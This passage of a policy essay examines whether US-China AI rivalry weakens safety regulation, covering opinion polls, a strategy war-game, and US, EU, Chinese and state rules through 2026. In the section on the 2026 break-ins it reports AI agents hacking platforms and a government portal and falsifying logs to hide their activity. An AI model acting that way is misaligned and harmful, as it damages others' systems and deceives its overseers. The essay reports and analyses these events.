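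These people may not be contradicting themselves, since they may think the rules would cause little delay or that America could keep its lead anyway. The question did not specify how much slower development would be or mention that China might overtake the United States. It also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about hackers stealing their medical records had a reason to choose the rules. Respondents were not asked which rules they wanted to keep.

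Speed was more popular in a Harris poll from the same spring, which worded the question differently. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 23 percent wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes. This is more than twice Gallup's 9 percent, perhaps because the Harris question mentioned a benefit of speed and did not mention removing any rules. Among baby boomers, 91 percent preferred slower development, compared with only 63 percent of millennials.

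A majority may still favour caution when a poll question mentions competition between countries. TIME reported in 2024 on a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could have chosen it out of hostility to China or concern about accidents.

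Americans take foreign threats seriously. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 87 percent think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States. It is less certain how many care about leading in AI. RAND published *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, whereas Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 43 percent called it extremely or very important. RAND also points to the popularity of DeepSeek's chatbot in America. People can tell a pollster that the country must beat China without giving anything up, and many Americans evidently had no objection to using a Chinese product.

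Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,152 adults again in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that more people were using AI, but trust remained low and optimism about its effects on jobs and the economy had fallen. These results give little reason to think that support for speed has grown since 2025.

### Other countries, officials and researchers

Europeans also favour caution in general terms. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports that 88 percent of people in the EU agreed in a 2017 Eurobarometer survey that AI and robots need careful management, compared with 82 percent of Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. Agreeing with this statement involves no trade-off, so the result does not show whether Europeans would accept slower development. Gallup's question has no obvious European equivalent.

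The evidence from China is thinner. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two leading institutions. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm. Some of these students may one day run companies or ministries, but they are not typical of the Chinese public, and they could be optimistic about AI and still want strict rules. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses a broader Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany, France and Britain. That survey covers military AI, so it does not show whether people would trade speed for safety in hospitals or laboratories.

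Surveys of officials rarely reach the people who decide on export controls or AI weapons. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) finds that support for AI regulation rose between 2022 and 2023, as did pessimism about AI's effects on the economy and democracy. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may explain the change. But these officials run towns and counties and have little reason to think about competing with China.

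A 2023 survey led by Katja Grace found 2,778 published AI researchers divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority. A laboratory's staff could therefore want more safety work without wanting to slow down.

### How Intelligence Rising works

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising puts players in the position of governments and companies that have to act without knowing what their rivals will do. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

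Players divide into four teams, two representing governments, such as the United States and China, and two representing technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn covers about two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two actions, such as recruiting engineers, proposing a treaty or hacking a rival, and divides its research effort among technologies. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The game also has a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

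Each technology unlocks more advanced ones. At the highest level, a team can deploy "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator then rolls to see whether the system is safe, and teams can prepare for this roll by researching safety. Several teams often reach this level on the final turn. If any of their systems is unsafe, the game ends badly.

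### What the players did

In the games, companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players worked on AI risks or were training to do so.

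Some players agreed to stop earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and these pauses often led to better endings. But agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one team usually cheated. Stability typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do. But the threat of attack did not reliably prevent the race in the game.

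Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided China had agreed to respect the independence of Western states. They now think such guarantees are often necessary, because a government that expects to lose its independence may see an attack as self-defence, but they admit that nobody knows how to make the winner keep its promise.

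### How much comes from the rules?

The designers built some of the results into the game. They wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments often fell behind. They also set a faster pace of progress than they expected in reality. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which may have given players the idea of cheating.

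The end of a game also encourages recklessness, because players do not face the customers, courts and rivals that a real company would after deploying an unsafe system. Players have also spent more than four hours on average working towards a powerful AI, and may want to see what happens. Their refusal to delay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although it shows that knowing about the risks was not enough to make them careful.

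The treatment of Taiwan also depends on the facilitator's judgement. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded and seized TSMC's factories, and sometimes benefited by restarting production. In reality, the factories would probably lose their foreign suppliers. If the facilitator ruled that the factories would stay closed, players representing China would have less reason to invade.

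The choice of players limits the findings further. Participants were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, who often felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Players usually portrayed China's government as at least as careful about safety as America's, but this reflects how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders would act. Even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

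The facilitators also designed the game and wrote up its lessons, and they completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Their account relies heavily on memory and uses phrases such as "quite a few games" in place of counts. A stronger study would use independent observers and run the same game many times with serving officials, telling a randomly chosen half of the teams that their rival was close behind. If those teams did less safety research or deployed sooner, that would be evidence that fear of a rival makes decision-makers less careful, at least in a game.

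## What governments did with safety rules while competing

Governments leave a public record of the safety rules they adopt, weaken and repeal. If competition makes states less careful, these rules should become looser as competition grows. Between 2023 and 2026, governments both tightened and loosened their rules, and officials who loosened them gave several reasons besides competition with a foreign rival.

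### Washington removes its federal rules

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to notify the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. Abiri writes that Trump treated safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership.

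But Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order as early as December 2023. In their July 2024 platform, the Republicans justified cancelling it by accusing Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, in a passage that does not mention China. Alarm at DeepSeek's R1 cannot explain the revocation either, because DeepSeek released the model that same day.

In Paris that February, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. He also complained about European rules on American technology companies and suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might be trying to protect themselves from competition, neither of which had to do with a strategic rival.

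About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The statement was not binding, so refusing to sign it did not remove any safeguards. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its institute in June. Both institutes continued to test models.

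Republicans in Congress then tried to stop US states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many of those senators regularly call for toughness towards China, so fear of China was evidently not enough to persuade them.

The White House continued its efforts to limit state AI laws in the Action Plan of July 2025, which told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that such tools might not free companies from the growing number of state laws. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband funding. He cited the race with foreign adversaries and the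 cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### Europe delays some duties and enforces others

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027. The same law moved the date for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

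The European Commission gave two main reasons for proposing the delay: the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and simpler rules would help European companies compete. Only the second reason concerns rivalry, and that rivalry is over business rather than military power.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information from them and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

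The EU loosened its rules for hiring software and medical devices while keeping those for frontier models. A government afraid of losing a race to AGI would probably do the reverse. But this is only limited evidence of caution, since most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, and European leaders may find it easier to be strict with foreign companies than with their own manufacturers.

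### China and the American states tighten

China has had binding rules on AI-generated images, video and sound since January 2023. In August 2023 it added rules for chatbots and other generative AI offered to the public. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the services' output must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Officials said the 2023 rules were meant to protect national security and the public interest while promoting the technology's healthy development.

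Concern for that development led regulators to soften the text. In a draft published in April 2023, they required companies to ensure that their training data and their systems' output were accurate. In the final version, they asked companies to work to improve accuracy, and they exempted research and systems not offered to the Chinese public. Much of what remained protects the Communist Party from unwelcome speech. China's government has mostly used voluntary guidance to address dangers such as losing control of an AI system. Its rules show that a country can regulate AI heavily and stay close to the frontier, but they provide little evidence of how binding safety tests would affect frontier research.

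California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, protect employees who raise concerns, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, saying it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. When he signed the new law, he said California could protect the public while its AI industry continued to grow.

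New York followed in December 2025 with a law that takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. Illinois said these restrictions were meant to protect patients and employees, and did not cite China.

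The states are a useful comparison with the federal government because they face the same foreign rival and regulate many of the same companies. California also has more to lose than any other state if rules drive AI companies away. So rivalry with China cannot by itself explain why California and the federal government went in opposite directions on safety rules. But governors are not responsible for national defence, so they may feel the pressure from China less than a president does.

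### After the break-ins of 2026

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked into other companies' systems.

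In response, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its higher-risk training. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to coordinate their pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

These events tested whether competition prevents governments from becoming more careful. The danger had become visible, no foreign enemy had caused it, and the companies that rules would slow down were themselves asking for a slower pace. If the American government had still refused to act, that would have been strong evidence that competition erodes caution.

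Trump at first refused AI safeguards. Xi called for them when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

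Yet Trump's administration had begun adding safeguards before the July break-ins. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both governments wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, says this was apparently a reaction to the risk of AI-assisted hacking. The break-ins can therefore explain only the later safeguards, chiefly a channel for reporting incidents to China and an accord with American companies.

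### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what models can do, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from entering other systems
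- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, although the signatories left open the possibility of its measures later becoming law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation.

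Outside auditors are potentially the most important part of the accord, because companies currently do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single way to test models. A company can therefore hire an auditor who asks easy questions. If companies also keep the audits private, they won't learn whether their competitors are being careful, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that information sustains restraint.

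On 3 December officials met the companies again and agreed the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). About nine weeks after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable but no published audit. Trump announced a federal task force on 4 October. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, but it is due to report on AI's risks as well as its opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

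### The dialogue with China

After Xi's September visit, both governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would be held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the November date but said only that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

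Bessent set out the aims in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

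Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

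The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua doesn't mention guardrails or a military rule. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Most of the evidence for the agreement is what two American politicians told reporters. A written commitment would be stronger evidence. Xi and Biden made one in 2024, when they agreed that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

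Even the warning channel needs national rules that the United States lacks. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to pass on. Companies that sign the White House accord promise to report to their own boards, whereas California's law requires reports to the state. By attacking state AI laws, the White House threatens one of the few American reporting systems that the channel could use.

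Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States and China may already be close to the limit of what they can agree on. The United States leads, but China is near enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. This fits the mathematical result that caution is especially hard for close rivals. It also fits the timing of the Shenzhen meeting, three days after the Commerce Department restricted China's use of rented American chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

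### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the view that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In its full form, people who hold this view believe that any extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

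- a country can keep the lead that it gains
- safety rules slow companies down substantially
- racing without rules makes the country safer overall

As evidence against a durable lead, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. This shows that rivals can catch up quickly on a particular test, but China is still about half a year behind on other tests. A country might also value staying half a year ahead, even if its lead never grows.

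How much a safety rule would reduce that lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose a country is 26 weeks ahead and requires three weeks of tests before each release. If its researchers work on the next model during the tests, its lead in released models falls to 23 weeks and stays there. If a rule instead slows all its research by 5 percent, the country loses 2.6 weeks every year, and its lead disappears after ten years. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why "regulation" is too broad a category. A country would gain little by giving up a short test before release, but it could eventually lose its lead under a rule that interferes with daily research.

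On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness and has encouraged cleaner technology. These findings may not apply to AI, because AI companies release new models every few months, while a car company has years to redesign an engine.

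Research on digital rules is less favourable to him. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues estimated that the EU's data-protection law caused about a third of apps to leave Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have misused personal data, so their disappearance was not entirely a loss, but the study still suggests that rules can discourage small developers. California's law avoids much of this problem because its main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

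The third assumption requires comparing two effects:

net security gain = value of the time gained − extra harm from accidents and misuse

Abiri thinks the second term is larger at every stage. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. The 2026 break-ins support his near-term prediction, since American models attacked an American platform and an allied government's data. They do not establish his stronger claim that deregulation guarantees the loss of control over AGI.

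Bessent argues the opposite, saying that Chinese models are behind the AI-based attacks on the United States and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Better models can certainly help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, but this justifies giving defenders early access to good models, which is compatible with testing them. His claim that all such attacks come from Chinese models also seems inconsistent with the July break-ins, though he may have meant only deliberate attacks.

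Abiri's argument is strongest against people who would trade any safeguard for any gain in speed. Few officials go that far. Even Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". A government could accept all of Abiri's evidence and still repeal a rule that costs a great deal and prevents little harm.

### Race talk as a danger in itself

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has criticised the language of an AI race since before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of race talk from those of an actual race. Even when nobody is racing, people who believe they are in a race may have less patience for public debate about how to use AI, and may see foreign researchers as enemies. Like Schmid and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave also warn that such talk can help start a real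 race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence have gone well beyond the evidence and have become a powerful argument against regulation and cooperation. Abiri accepts the race for the sake of argument, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether China is racing. A Chinese crash programme to build superintelligence would therefore weaken his argument much more than Abiri's.

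Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how talk of an AI race can weaken safety standards even if nobody repeals a rule. Engineers judge a dangerous system against a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that Americans set such limits through public institutions during the Cold War. They think AI companies now use a supposed arms race to justify setting their own, looser limits, which could leave the armed forces with unreliable systems that enemies can exploit.

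Their nuclear example shows that a country can be careful about a technology while competing over it. But Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, and the weapons programme was far less careful. In December 1949, three months after the Soviet bomb test, the American government deliberately released radioactive iodine from its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to practise detecting Soviet production, without telling the people living nearby. Rivalry may therefore reduce caution most in military and secret work, where ordinary safety law has the least influence.

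### The case for light rules

The best argument for light rules is that governments know little about how AI will develop, so detailed rules may address the wrong danger and be hard to remove later. This argument applies regardless of competition with China. Biden's reporting threshold illustrates the problem. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 matched GPT-4. An American company could have trained a model of similar ability without reporting it. Any fixed limit on compute becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

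Safety rules also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. If approval delays a medical AI system by six months, some patients who would have benefited will die, though nobody can identify them afterwards. Large companies can afford lawyers and testers more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and negligence already cover many harms. On this view, companies and outside auditors should first learn which tests work, and lawmakers should then turn those into law.

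This approach is reasonable for harms that are small or reversible, because courts can compensate victims and companies can learn from mistakes. It is much weaker for a disaster that a company could never pay for. It also depends on the public learning what goes wrong, but companies have reason to hide embarrassing incidents, and a purely voluntary system lets them. Reporting duties like California's solve much of this problem at fairly low cost, so people who favour light rules have good reason to support them.

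### Separating rivalry from other causes

Politicians may loosen a rule because they fear a rival state, are responding to lobbying, dislike regulation in general, or think the rule costs too much. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Cause | What it predicts | An episode that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Governments loosen frontier and military rules first, and accept rules that bind the rival too | Trump rejected guardrails in September but accepted joint ones in November |
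| Lobbying | Rules change as companies have asked, even where no rival is involved | The Action Plan's authors supported AI companies' right to train on copyrighted work |
| Ideology | Rules change when another party takes power, in AI and in other industries | The Action Plan told officials to delete references to diversity and climate change from guidance on AI risk |
| Compliance cost | Governments postpone expensive or unclear duties and keep the rest | The EU delayed duties whose technical standards were late |

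Comparing AI with other industries helps to separate the effect of rivalry from that of general deregulation. In January 2025 Trump told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, so his administration would probably have loosened AI rules even if China had no AI industry. The EU also postponed environmental reporting requirements for companies, which are unrelated to AI. Only loosening that goes beyond a government's general policy is good evidence that rivalry over AI contributed.

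Companies also disagreed with one another. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both cited international competition in their advice on the Action Plan, and OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state laws and supported California's law. Lobbying alone does not predict which company will get its way. Fear of China may decide the outcome by making one company's request more persuasive. Lobbying and rivalry would then work together, and, as in Gan's model, there would be no single correct figure for each cause's share.

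Trump's change of position in November shows how hard it is to separate rivalry from other causes. Rivalry could explain the change, because joint guardrails would reduce the United States' lead less than rules it adopted alone. But between September and November, midterm voters had shown their opposition to unlimited data-centre construction, and technology outages had led Trump to replace his cyber director. He also said he would reject regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", a concern about wealth that he could have without any rival.

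The joint guardrails could show more clearly whether rivalry with China has kept Washington from making safety tests compulsory. If both countries agree to the same tests before release, and each can check that the other carries them out, neither will lose ground by being careful. If Washington still refuses to make the tests compulsory, fear of China would no longer be a convincing explanation. If it accepts them after rejecting similar tests that would have bound only the US, rivalry was probably a large part of the obstacle.
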